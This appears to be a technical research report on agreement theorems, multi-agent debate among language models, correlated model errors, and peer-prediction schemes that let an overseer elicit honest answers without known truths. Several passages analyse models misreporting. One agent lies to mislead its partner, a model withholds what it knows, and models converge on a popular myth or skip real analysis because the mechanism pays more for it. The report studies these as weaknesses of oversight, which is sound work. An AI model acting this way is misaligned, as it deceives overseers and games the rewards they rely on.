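Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for a claim is p and B's is q. Let M be the set of states consistent with the agents' common knowledge. A's possible signals divide M into groups, and A's posterior is p in every group, since otherwise p wouldn't be common knowledge. A's probability for the claim given M is a weighted average of these posteriors, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, B's probability given M is q. If A and B share a prior, they assign the claim the same probability given M, so p = q. If their priors differ, these probabilities can differ too.

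The theorem doesn't cover how estimates become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that alternating announcements, like those in the first section, can make them common knowledge. If there are finitely many states, the process ends in agreement.

For example, suppose a program has one bug, which is equally likely to be in any of nine modules and is a security risk only in module 3 or 4. A's tests show whether the bug is in modules 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B's tests show whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what the other's tests can show, and the bug is in module 1. The two then discuss the probability of a security risk:

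- A announces 1/3. B can now rule out modules 7–9, because A would have said 0.
- B's own tests leave modules 1–4, so B announces 1/2.
- A announces 1/3 again. This tells B something new, because if the bug were in module 4, B's last announcement would have made A certain of it.
- B rules out module 4 and announces 1/3.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) asked how long such conversations take. His answer relies on a fact he credits to Hanson. If A and B share a prior, then once A has announced an estimate, A expects B's next estimate to equal it on average. For example, if B puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and A replies with 90%, A should expect B's next estimate to average 90%, though people who disagree rarely expect anything like that.

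Each announcement therefore raises the average squared estimate, taken over the common prior, by the average squared change from the previous announcement. As long as the probability that the agents differ by more than ε is at least δ, each announcement adds at least δε². This average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements. In the bug example, it rises from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27 and then stops.

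With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,000 messages. It doesn't depend on how much the agents know, and it stays on the same order even when each message is only two bits long. Calculating the estimates is much harder. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. For these values, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 8 billion.

### What remains when priors differ

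Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.5 that a proof is valid and B starts with 0.8. Both know this, and both see the same piece of evidence, which is four times as likely if the proof is valid. A's odds go from 1 to 4 and B's from 4 to 16, so A's posterior is 0.80 and B's is 0.94. Neither learns anything when they announce these figures, because each could have calculated the other's in advance, so repeating the exchange doesn't bring them any closer to agreement.

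More shared evidence would narrow the gap, but it has to come from outside the conversation. After two more pieces of the same strength, A would be at 0.985 and B at 0.996.

If A alone had seen the evidence, B could infer its strength from A's estimate of 0.80, because B knows A's prior. A would still end at 0.80 and B at 0.94.

When agents are wrong about each other's priors, they can agree by mistake. Suppose again that only A has seen the evidence, but each agent assumes that the other shares its own prior. A announces 0.80. B started at 0.80, so it concludes that A has seen nothing relevant and also announces 0.80. A takes this to mean that B has accepted A's evidence and has none of its own. They agree on 0.80, although A's evidence should have moved B to 0.94.

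Aaronson describes an argument, which he associates with Cowen and Hanson, that such differences in priors can't be basic. On this argument, two people had the same prior before whatever made their priors differ, so they differ only in their experiences since. Even if the cause was genetic, each can ask why their own genes deserve more trust than the other's. But the argument is about what agents ought to believe, and two models that calculate from priors of 0.5 and 0.8 will still end up at 0.80 and 0.94.

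### Almost common priors

*Almost common priors* (Hellman, 2013) measures how far agents are from sharing a prior. For each agent, Hellman considers the set of all priors that would produce the agent's posteriors in each state. The prior distance between two agents is the smallest total variation distance between a prior in one agent's set and a prior in the other's. It is zero exactly when some common prior fits both agents' posteriors.

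If the prior distance is d and the agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors differ by at most d. In the proof example, the distance after the shared evidence is 0.14, exactly the gap between 0.80 and 0.94. The distance also limits betting. If neither side of a bet can win or lose more than s, it can't be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain more than d × s. In Lipman's example of an asset worth 1 or 2, the prior distance is 1/3, and each side of a trade at 3/2 wins or loses 1/2. Each trader expects to gain 1/6, the most the bound allows.

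The priors that agents started from may not matter. Hellman gives an example with eight states. Player 1's prior assigns 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. Player 2's assigns 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. Player 1 then learns whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and player 2 learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now considers the remaining states equally likely, as if both had started with 1/8 for every state. Aumann's theorem therefore applies to them even though their original priors differed.

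Hellman also proves that agents reach a common prior if they keep learning. With two agents and D states, this takes at most D − c + 1 steps, where c is the total number of different signals the two could initially receive. A step is any event that lets at least one agent distinguish states it couldn't distinguish before. The number of steps doesn't depend on how far apart the agents started.

This result is weaker than it might seem. The proof example has two states, valid and flawed, and neither agent has private information, so c is 2 and one step is enough. But the only possible step is for one agent to find out whether the proof is valid. If A finds out, its posterior becomes 0 or 1, which is compatible with any prior, including B's.

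### Building a common prior during the conversation

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, combines Hellman's result with Aaronson's. This is the newest version of the paper whose account of debate came up earlier. Nayebi's agents, which may be people or AI systems, start with different priors and proceed as follows:

1. They announce their current estimates and use what they hear to rule out states.
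2. After each round, they check whether any common prior fits all their posteriors. The first section used the same kind of test. If no common prior fits, they go back to step 1.
3. Once one fits, they all adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

For N agents and M tasks, Nayebi's bound is on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For two agents and one task, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constants. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is D + 40,000 messages, compared with 2,000 under Aaronson's bound.

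Most of the difference between 40,000 and 2,000 does not come from priors. Nayebi takes the second term from Aaronson's result for several agents and gives it as proportional to 1/(δε)², but Aaronson's summary of that result has 1/(δε²), which would again give 2,000. The increase from starting without a common prior is therefore D. If a state specifies which of a proof's 20 steps are valid, D is about a million, and with 100 steps it is about 10³⁰. Nayebi notes that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

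The first stage also appears to have a gap, though this objection is original to this report and nobody has reviewed it independently. Nayebi argues that as long as agents disagree, someone will soon receive a "surprising" message that rules out some states. With a common prior, this follows from Aumann's theorem, because if no message can surprise anyone, the estimates are common knowledge and must be equal. Without a common prior, it doesn't follow. The agents at 0.80 and 0.94 disagree by more than 0.1, but neither can surprise the other. No common prior fits their posteriors, so they would repeat steps 1 and 2 forever. Hellman's theorem gives the number of times agents must learn something, but it doesn't guarantee that they can learn it from each other.

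The same thing happens whenever two agents have told each other everything they know and are still uncertain about the truth. Hellman's condition then guarantees a common prior only if the agents have identified the exact state. Nayebi's upper bound therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as a continuing supply of new evidence.

Nayebi proves that for some tasks and priors, every protocol, with or without this step, needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. This bound doesn't include D or the distance between priors, so it doesn't show that agreement takes much more communication when priors differ. A stronger bound, MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), includes both, where ν is the minimum distance between the agents' priors. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the term Dν is 100,000. But this bound covers only protocols that first establish a common prior in roughly the way described above,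 and in which each bit shifts the agents' beliefs by a limited factor. Nayebi's main practical advice is that developers keep M small by seeking agreement on a few objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

### Knowing what the other agent could know

Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that the agents' information partitions are common knowledge. An agent's partition describes which states it can tell apart. In the bug example, B doesn't know the result of A's tests, but it knows which results are possible. Otherwise it couldn't have inferred anything from A's estimate of 1/3.

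Aaronson handles this by counting what the agents know as part of the state of the world. This greatly increases the number of states, which doesn't affect his bound but makes D much larger in Nayebi's. For two language models, a state would have to describe everything relevant that either might have learned.

If two agents have different priors, each must also know the other's prior in order to work out what the other would announce in each state. Nayebi assumes that agents with limited computing power can each sample from every other agent's prior. His protocol thus lets agents have different priors but still requires them to know one another's.

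These agents also need an enormous amount of computation. In Nayebi's example, two agents have one task, a common prior and very loose tolerances of 1/2. Making them indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians would take a number of basic operations estimated to have about 19 trillion digits.

### Calibration in place of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with conditions that can be checked against data. In its main example, a doctor and a machine learning model discuss a new case each day. The model has learned from more patients, while the doctor can observe things that are hard to record. They take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

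The central condition is conversation calibration. In every round, and for every pair of estimates v and w, the outcome must average v over the days on which a party says v right after the other party has said w.

Suppose the model first estimates a 0.7 probability of disease for each of 200 patients, and 140 of them have the disease. The model is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The doctor then estimates 0.5 for half the patients and 0.9 for the other half. These estimates are also calibrated, since 50 of the first 100 patients and 90 of the second 100 have the disease. If the model keeps its estimate at 0.7, it is still calibrated over all 200 patients but not within either group. To be conversation calibrated, it has to change its estimate to 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second.

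This change lowers the model's average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount each prediction moved. If both parties are conversation calibrated, each round in which they differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of days lowers the average squared error by at least δε². The argument is the same as Aaronson's, with recorded outcomes in place of the prior.

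Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of days, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. On the days they agree, their final predictions are more accurate than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

| Result | What the agents need | Messages or rounds, ignoring constants | With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
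| Aaronson | A common prior and known partitions | 1/(δε²) | 2,000 |
| Nayebi, two agents and one task | Known partitions and, apparently, continuing new evidence | D + 1/(ε²δ²) | D + 40,000 |
| Collina and colleagues | Conversation calibration, checked against outcomes | 1/(ε²δ) | 2,000 |

If the doctor only has to choose a treatment, the two can tell each other which one they think is best. Agreement then takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 200 for the same values, where ε now measures how much worse one party considers the other's choice.

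Under these conditions, the two parties can't keep disagreeing at 0.80 and 0.94. If they keep giving those figures for the same set of proofs, at least one of them is miscalibrated, because the fraction of those proofs that are valid can't equal both. Collina and colleagues also show that Bayesians with a correct prior automatically meet their conditions. For two Bayesians who share such a prior, their theorem gives Aaronson's result for a single conversation.

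The algorithm can make any model conversation-calibrated, whoever the model talks to. But the doctor must be conversation-calibrated too, and the algorithm can't ensure that. The algorithm also needs the outcomes, which an overseer doesn't have if she can't check a model's answers. She could calibrate the models on questions with known answers, but the theorem wouldn't cover the questions she can't check.

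### Strategic reports

All these results assume that agents announce their real estimates, but the exchange doesn't reward them for doing so. In the bug example, suppose the bug is in module 5 and B wants A to believe there is a security risk. A's tests point to modules 4–6, so A announces 1/3. B's tests point to modules 5–8, so its honest reply would be 0. If B says 1/2 instead, A concludes that B's tests point to modules 1–4 and that the bug must be in module 4. A then announces 1 and B says it agrees, so both report certainty in a false claim even though they share a correct prior.

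Calibration gives some protection against exaggeration. If the model gives some patients a 0.9 chance of having the disease when only 70% of such patients have it, a doctor who stays calibrated will learn from the outcomes to answer 0.7. As long as the model keeps giving 0.9, the two won't agree, so the theorem's guarantees no longer apply, but the doctor's answers will still match the outcomes.

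A calibrated party can still withhold information. Suppose the model can identify exactly which 140 of the 200 patients have the disease but reports 0.7 for all of them. If the doctor can't tell the patients apart and also reports 0.7 for each, both are conversation calibrated and they agree at once. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only small improvements from short conversations.

### Agreement and accuracy

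Aaronson says that his analysis ignores whether the agents' estimates match reality. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

Even honest agents with a correct shared prior can agree too soon. Suppose the result of a calculation has the right sign exactly when the calculation contains an even number of sign errors. Agent A knows whether the number of errors in the first half is odd or even, and agent B knows this for the second half. If odd and even are equally likely for each half, both agents announce a probability of 1/2 that the sign is right. They agree immediately and learn nothing from the exchange, although their combined information is enough to tell whether the sign is right.

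*Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses multi-agent debate, a common practice in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Unlike the debaters discussed earlier, these models don't defend assigned sides before a judge. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent adds the answers it read from other agents to its tallies.

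The paper proves that if the neighbours' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own, the agent's belief is a martingale: its expected value in the next round equals its current value. For example, an agent with three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it has four neighbours that are each right with probability 0.6, it will add 2.4 correct answers on average, giving 5.4 out of 9, or 0.6 again. Its belief may rise as high as 0.78 or fall as low as 0.33 by chance, but discussion doesn't raise it on average.

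This result depends on the agents adding up answers without accounting for how much more likely each answer would be if it were correct. A Bayesian listener takes this into account and gains from the exchange. In the proof example from the first section, a model that correctly found a proof valid raises its posterior from 0.80 to 0.85 on average after hearing the other model's honest impression.

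Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate if it makes agents' answers more alike without making each agent more accurate. In an illustrative example (not from the paper), five agents are each right with probability 0.6. If they vote independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all give the same answer, and their average accuracy stays the same, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Models may also agree because they share a misconception.

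Later papers have looked for ways to make discussion improve accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the correct answer tends to rise if agents also state their confidence and that confidence is positively correlated with being correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) achieves a similar rise by training models to criticise the arguments they read, provided their criticism tends to favour the correct answer. Both methods add information about the truth that the simple tally lacks.

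The martingale result describes some real models better than others. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion among copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave little improvement over a vote, much as the result predicts. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer and slightly larger model, consistently did better with discussion than with voting.

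## Do models trained on overlapping data hold nearly the same prior?

Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so two models might hold similar probabilities. Different models do pick the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance, but models with very different probabilities can still give similar answers. Peer prediction also depends on the probability that a model assigns to another model's answer, which none of the similarity studies discussed below measured.

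### The case for a common prior

Economists often defend the common prior with the Harsanyi doctrine. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) explains this as the view that people can rationally hold different probabilities only if they have had different information. Aumann concedes that his theorem, described in the last section, might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He doesn't think this settles the matter, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

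Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, contrasts probabilities with tastes. People ask experts how likely something is, but it would be odd to ask an expert what one ought to like. Aumann also defends shared priors on practical grounds, since theories predict much less if priors can differ. In his example, careful play in a zero-sum game guarantees one player a gain of 1 at the other's expense, but both players can expect to gain 3 if their priors differ.

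Aumann counts experience, upbringing and genes as information. By that definition, everything that distinguishes two language models is also information, including their training data, random seeds and post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The models would then share a prior almost by definition. But that prior would predate training, and a trained model doesn't use it to predict other models.

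In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) asks what the prior stage in a common-prior model represents. If the model only represents people's current beliefs about one another, there was no prior stage, and an assumption about it has no clear meaning. If the stage was real, people must once have assigned probabilities to their own future actions, which Gul finds problematic.

Two language models fine-tuned from the same base model started out giving identical probabilities. However, fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, which is generally not the same as updating by Bayes' rule. The resulting differences between the models need not reflect differences in information.

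Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate the assumption as a condition on current beliefs, so it doesn't require an earlier stage at which agents shared a prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal and suggests interpreting the assumption to mean that agents reason symmetrically. Copies of one model fit that reading well, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same prompt.

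Morris took up Aumann's question about tastes and probabilities in 1995 and was not persuaded that rationality requires common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the claim that "anything can happen" once priors differ, and credits Morris as the inspiration. Hellman's bound from the last section supports that argument.

In Aumann's model, everyone also knows everyone's prior, because a complete description of the world includes those priors. AI models may lack this mutual knowledge, and peer prediction can then fail in the way the first section described.

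### Agents that know where their priors came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives a formal version of the last section's argument about the origins of priors. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Hanson asks what each would have believed before learning which prior they would get. He calls these earlier beliefs a pre-prior, q, and requires that

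q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E),

where E is any event, p₁ is the astronomer's own prior and p₂ is the other's. In other words, learning which priors the two received should lead the astronomer to exactly the prior they have.

Suppose the astronomer thinks the universe would be just as likely to be finite if the two had received each other's priors. The formula gives p₁(E) in the actual case and p₂(E) in the swapped case, and these must be equal, so the astronomers can't disagree. To keep a different prior, each must believe that the process that produced their own prior was better at tracking the truth.

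Hanson doesn't discuss AI, but his argument applies most directly to random seeds. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, changing only the seed, and one version gives a drug a 0.7 probability of working while the other gives it 0.6. Swapping the seeds would have swapped the probabilities without changing the drug. Neither version can therefore keep its probability and satisfy Hanson's condition, unless it treats the seed as having depended on whether the drug works. If these were the only two possible seeds and were equally likely, both versions could satisfy the condition by adopting 0.65.

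The mixture of training data is harder to classify. If only one model has read a trial of the drug, it has more information, and the two can disagree under Hanson's argument. But the models may also differ because one developer happened to collect more text by optimists. Hanson makes a similar point about children who copy the adults around them. There is little evidence that some children are better at choosing which adults to copy, so the differences in what they come to believe don't justify different priors.

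Post-training can make a model's probabilities depend on the truth, for example if the developer rewards answers that match checked results. A model trained this way has some reason to trust its prior over that of a model trained to please raters. But if both models accept that reason, the second should adopt the first one's prior. The disagreement can persist only if they also disagree about which training was better.

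*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a blog post on Hanson's paper, calls the argument "not clearly right". It discusses the reply that no prior rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so an agent that finds a bias in its prior's origin doesn't automatically have to give up that prior. In any case, ordinary training doesn't enforce Hanson's condition, so the two versions would keep using 0.7 and 0.6.

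### Why shared data might not be enough

A simpler argument is that models trained on the same evidence should end up with the same beliefs. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) calls this the most common justification for assuming that people have similar priors. The paper examines the argument by modeling two people who start from different priors and then see the same endless sequence of signals.

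The argument works if both people are certain how to interpret the signals. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how it fails otherwise. Two models read an unlimited number of reviews of a product, 60% of them favourable. Both hold these assumptions:

- If the product is good, the share of favourable reviews is either 60% or 90%, with equal probability.
- If it is bad, the share is 30% with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4 the seller has bought enough praise to raise it to 60%.

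A share of 60% is twice as likely for a good product as for a bad one, so the reviews double the odds that the product is good. A model that starts with a probability of 0.5 ends at 0.67, and one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.89. More reviews can't bring them closer, because both already have the exact share. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, by the same economists, shows when even slight uncertainty about the signals leaves substantial disagreement.

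Training data from the web contains many sources of doubtful reliability. Models trained on overlapping data should therefore agree on facts that reliable sources state plainly, such as the capital of France, but agree less consistently on disputed ones, where an overseer is more likely to need help.

### What a language model's prior would be

A model's "prior" could refer to any of three kinds of probability:

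- **Text probabilities** are what the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Anyone with sufficient access can read them off exactly, but they mix beliefs with style. If one model always opens with "Yes" and another with "Correct", the total variation distance between their text distributions is 1, the maximum, even if they agree about everything.
- **Answer probabilities** are what the model assigns to the possible answers before it sees evidence, such as a 0.5 probability that a proof is valid before reading it.
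- **Peer forecasts** are what the model assigns to another model's possible answers, given its own.

Peer prediction rewards a model based on another model's report, so the model needs to forecast that report. Its own opinion of the proof matters only if it changes that forecast.

Two models can assign the same probabilities to answers and still forecast their peers' answers differently. In the proof example, both models start at 0.5 and each impression is right 80% of the time. A model that finds a proof valid should expect its peer to agree with probability 0.68 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always make the same mistakes, and 0.60 if they never make mistakes on the same proof. Its forecast therefore depends on how much overlap it assumes between their errors. Training two models on the same text may make them err together without making either model's forecasts account for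 the shared errors.

### Models without a single prior

An agent has a prior in the strict sense only if one probability distribution accounts for all its forecasts, which imposes conditions a researcher can check. In an example from Aumann's paper, a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely at first. After seeing one head, a Bayesian gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The forecast is also 2/3 after three heads and a tail, in any order.

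A Bayesian's forecasts are also a martingale, in the sense explained in the last section. After one head, the next toss will raise the forecast to 3/4 if it is heads and lower it to 1/2 if it is tails. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected forecast is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

the same as before. To test a language model, a researcher can put a series of tosses in the prompt, have the model generate the next toss many times, and ask for a new forecast after each version. If the average of the new forecasts differs from the original, no single prior explains the model's behaviour. This tests in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

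Some models fail an easier test, which is to keep the same probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. The order doesn't affect which option is right. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked 24 models the same 500 questions four times, each time moving the options to different letters. Llama-3.2-1B, the clearest failure, answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. It was accurate when the right answer was at A and worse than guessing when it was anywhere else. Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate at every letter.

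Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Ali put five solved questions before each new one, Llama-3-8B tended to copy their answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its answers still depended on which examples it was given.

An incoherent model can still be honest in a peer-prediction scheme, because honesty depends only on its forecast at the moment it reports. But its forecast under one prompt may not apply under another. Incoherence also undermines designs that use several forecasts from the same model, such as the one that infers a signal from whether a forecast rises or falls. If rewording the question moves the forecast more than the evidence does, that mechanism will record the wrong signal.

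### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
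| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM implies about 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

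Some pairs of models are much closer than the average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts three-quarters of all errors while the others attract an eighth each. Two models that chose independently would then agree on 59% of their shared errors, which is almost the average rate on HELM. An option might be tempting because it matches a misconception in the training data, or just because it resembles the right answer.

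Ali looked for a different sign of shared ignorance. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, a model that misses one question requiring it should tend to miss the others. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest such pattern grouped questions by the letter of the right answer, not by their content, and it depended heavily on Llama-3.2-1B.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. What remained was barely significant and came mainly from two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't rule out shared gaps in knowledge. In simulations, the test usually missed a second skill half as strong as overall skill, and Ali didn't test whether common training data made the near-duplicates fail together. The study recorded only whether answers were right, so it doesn't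 explain why models choose the same wrong option. But letter preferences may account for some of the agreement Kim and colleagues found, since both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions.

### What correlated forecasts reveal

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected probabilities instead of multiple-choice answers, which show only which option a model prefers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older than today's leading models, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their prompts included background on each question but not the outcome. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

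The correlation exaggerates how similar the forecasts were. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters each picked numbers at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions came out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. This isn't a baseline for Spiro's models, because real forecasters do better than random ones, but it shows that errors can be highly correlated without the forecasts being similar.

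Spiro's figures allow a better comparison, because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. If two models have error correlation r, average errors b₁ and b₂, and standard deviations of error s₁ and s₂, the mean squared difference between their forecasts is

s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂ + (b₁ − b₂)².

Each s² is the model's Brier score (its mean squared error) minus b². For GPT-4o and Claude, the Brier scores are 0.183 and 0.161, the average errors (b) are 0.118 and 0.071, and r is 0.822. These values give a mean squared difference of 0.060, whose square root is 0.25. The square root is 0.29 for each of the other two pairs.

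The root-mean-square difference between the models' forecasts was 25 to 29 percentage points. The average gap was smaller, because a root mean square gives more weight to large disagreements. Still, the models did not give nearly the same probabilities, at least on questions about future events. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between two forecasts is also their total variation distance. In the item example, honesty was safe up to a distance of 0.126, but that limit applies to peer forecasts, and Spiro's models were forecasting events.

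Spiro suggests several possible causes of the correlated errors, including overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architectures, but doesn't separate them. Goel and colleagues also used models' probabilities, in a 2025 measure of similarity. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure uses the full distribution over answers and adjusts for accuracy, and the study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

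Jha and colleagues showed that one model's numerical representations of text can be translated into another's, and Wolfram and Schein found consistent activity at similar depths in different networks. Kim and colleagues cite both findings and think they might explain why models make the same mistakes. But similar representations don't show that models share a prior. Two models could represent the difference between valid and flawed proofs in the same way and still disagree about how common flawed proofs are.

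### Why matching answers don't establish matching priors

A model's answer shows which option it gives the highest probability, but not how high that probability is. If one model gives "valid" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51, both will answer "valid", although their distributions are 0.48 apart. Two models that give it 0.51 and 0.49 will give opposite answers, although their distributions are only 0.02 apart.

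Two agents can give the same probability and still hold different beliefs. In the coin example, an agent that has seen one head and an agent that has seen three heads and a tail both forecast heads with probability 2/3. If both then see a tail, the first lowers its forecast to 0.50 and the second only to 0.57. Similarly, two models can give the same forecast before reading a proof and different ones afterwards.

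Models that match in all these respects may still mispredict each other, so a researcher has to measure their peer forecasts to find out whether peer prediction would be safe with a particular set of models.

### Measuring peer forecasts

The measurement could work as follows:

1. Take a sample of the questions that the mechanism will be used for, with the same prompts, and have each model answer them.
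2. After each answer, ask the model how likely a named peer is to give each possible answer.
3. For each question, calculate the total variation distance between this forecast and the one the mechanism would use after the same answer.
4. Compare the distance with the tolerance g/W from the section on differing priors, where g is the truth margin and W is the spread of the payment differences.

The distances should stay separate for each question and each pair of models. If a model's forecast is 0.2 too high on one question and 0.2 too low on another, the errors average to zero even though both forecasts may be outside the tolerance. Averaging over pairs would also hide near-duplicates. Ali's results also suggest drawing each answer with its own random seed and rotating the options, so that a preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a belief about the peer.

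The table below applies the comparison to three hypothetical models in the item example. In that example, the mechanism forecasts the probability that a peer reports "high" as 0.664 after a report of "high" and 0.411 after a report of "low". The tolerance is 0.126.

| Model | Forecast of a peer's "high" after seeing "high" | Forecast after seeing "low" | Larger distance from the mechanism | Best report after seeing "low" |
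|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.04 | "low" |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.15 | "high" |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.24 | "low" |

Model X is within the tolerance and reports honestly. Model Y is outside it and lies after seeing "low". Model Z is even further from the mechanism but reports honestly, because its forecasts are more extreme than the mechanism's in the right direction. Being within the tolerance is therefore sufficient for honest reporting but not necessary. To check whether a model outside the tolerance will be honest, a researcher can use the model's own forecast to calculate its expected payment for each report.

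Peer forecasts can show whether a model expects to gain by lying, but the comparison doesn't test whether the models have a common prior. Lipman's result from the first section (an early version appears in *Approximately Common Priors*, 1995) implies that peer forecasts alone can't refute a common prior if the models' priors rule out the same events.

Forecasts of a peer's answers are easy to score because the researcher sees what the peer answered. She can reward the forecasts with a proper scoring rule and check their calibration without knowing which answers are true. She can also use the peers' answers to correct the mechanism's own forecasts. To estimate how often a peer answers "high" when a model has answered "low", with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, she needs about 385 questions on which the model answered "low". If the model answers "low" only 2% of the time, she needs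 about 19,000 questions in total.

A model's stated forecast may also differ from the expectation that guides its report. A researcher could check this by changing the payments so that the stated forecast implies a different best report, then seeing whether the model's report changes to match.

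## Does shared training data make answers true or only make them match?

Shared training data makes models' answers match, but it makes them true only where the data is right. The overlap that brings two models' priors closer also gives them the same mistakes, and a mechanism with no known answers to check against can reward matching answers whether they are right or wrong. This can happen even if the models have exactly the same prior and it is accurate.

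### A myth that pays better than the truth

The following example, including the later calculations that use it, is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. An overseer asks two models whether each of many claims about drugs is true. Half of the claims are true. Each model has two pieces of information about every claim:

- **A clue**, which it gets by analysing trial data. The clue is right 70% of the time, and the two models' errors are independent.
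- **A myth**, which is the verdict of a popular website that both models read in training. They recall the same verdict 95% of the time. The site calls half of all claims true, but its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Both models and the overseer know all these figures and know that the website is worthless. The models therefore share a prior, know that they share it, and have the right frequencies.

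Suppose each model may report only one bit, "true" or "false", and the overseer pays for mutual information. This measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about the other on average. If each report is "true" half the time and the two match with probability m, their mutual information in bits is

1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m).

Two clues match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so they carry very little information about each other.

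| What both models report | Match rate | Mutual information | Payment under correlated agreement | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 58% | 0.019 bits | 0.08 | 70% |
| Myth | 95% | 0.714 bits | 0.45 | 50% |

The myth scores about 38 times as high as the clue. The score that Qiu and colleagues use for language models would give the same ratio on average if the expert's probabilities were accurate. The ratio is 5.6 under correlated agreement and about 32 under the determinant score.

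Reporting the clue is still an equilibrium, because a model whose peer reports a clue earns nothing by reporting the myth, so the mechanism is incentive compatible. But reporting the myth is also an equilibrium, and both models earn more from it.

The scores would be the same if the website were right about 90% of claims. The models would still match 95% of the time and score 0.714 bits, but about 88% of their reports would be right. The overseer therefore can't tell from the scores whether the models are reporting a myth or a fact.

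If the models can report both bits, they earn 0.732 bits by reporting both honestly, which is more than they can earn any other way. The overseer then gets the clue as well and can compare the two bits across many claims. The bits agree half the time if the website is worthless, but about 65% of the time if it is right about 90% of claims. This comparison works only if the clues are better than chance and don't depend on the website.

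The clue adds only 2.6% to the reward a model gets from the myth alone. If analysing the trial data reduces its reward by more than that, for instance because training penalises long reasoning, the model gets a higher reward by skipping the analysis.
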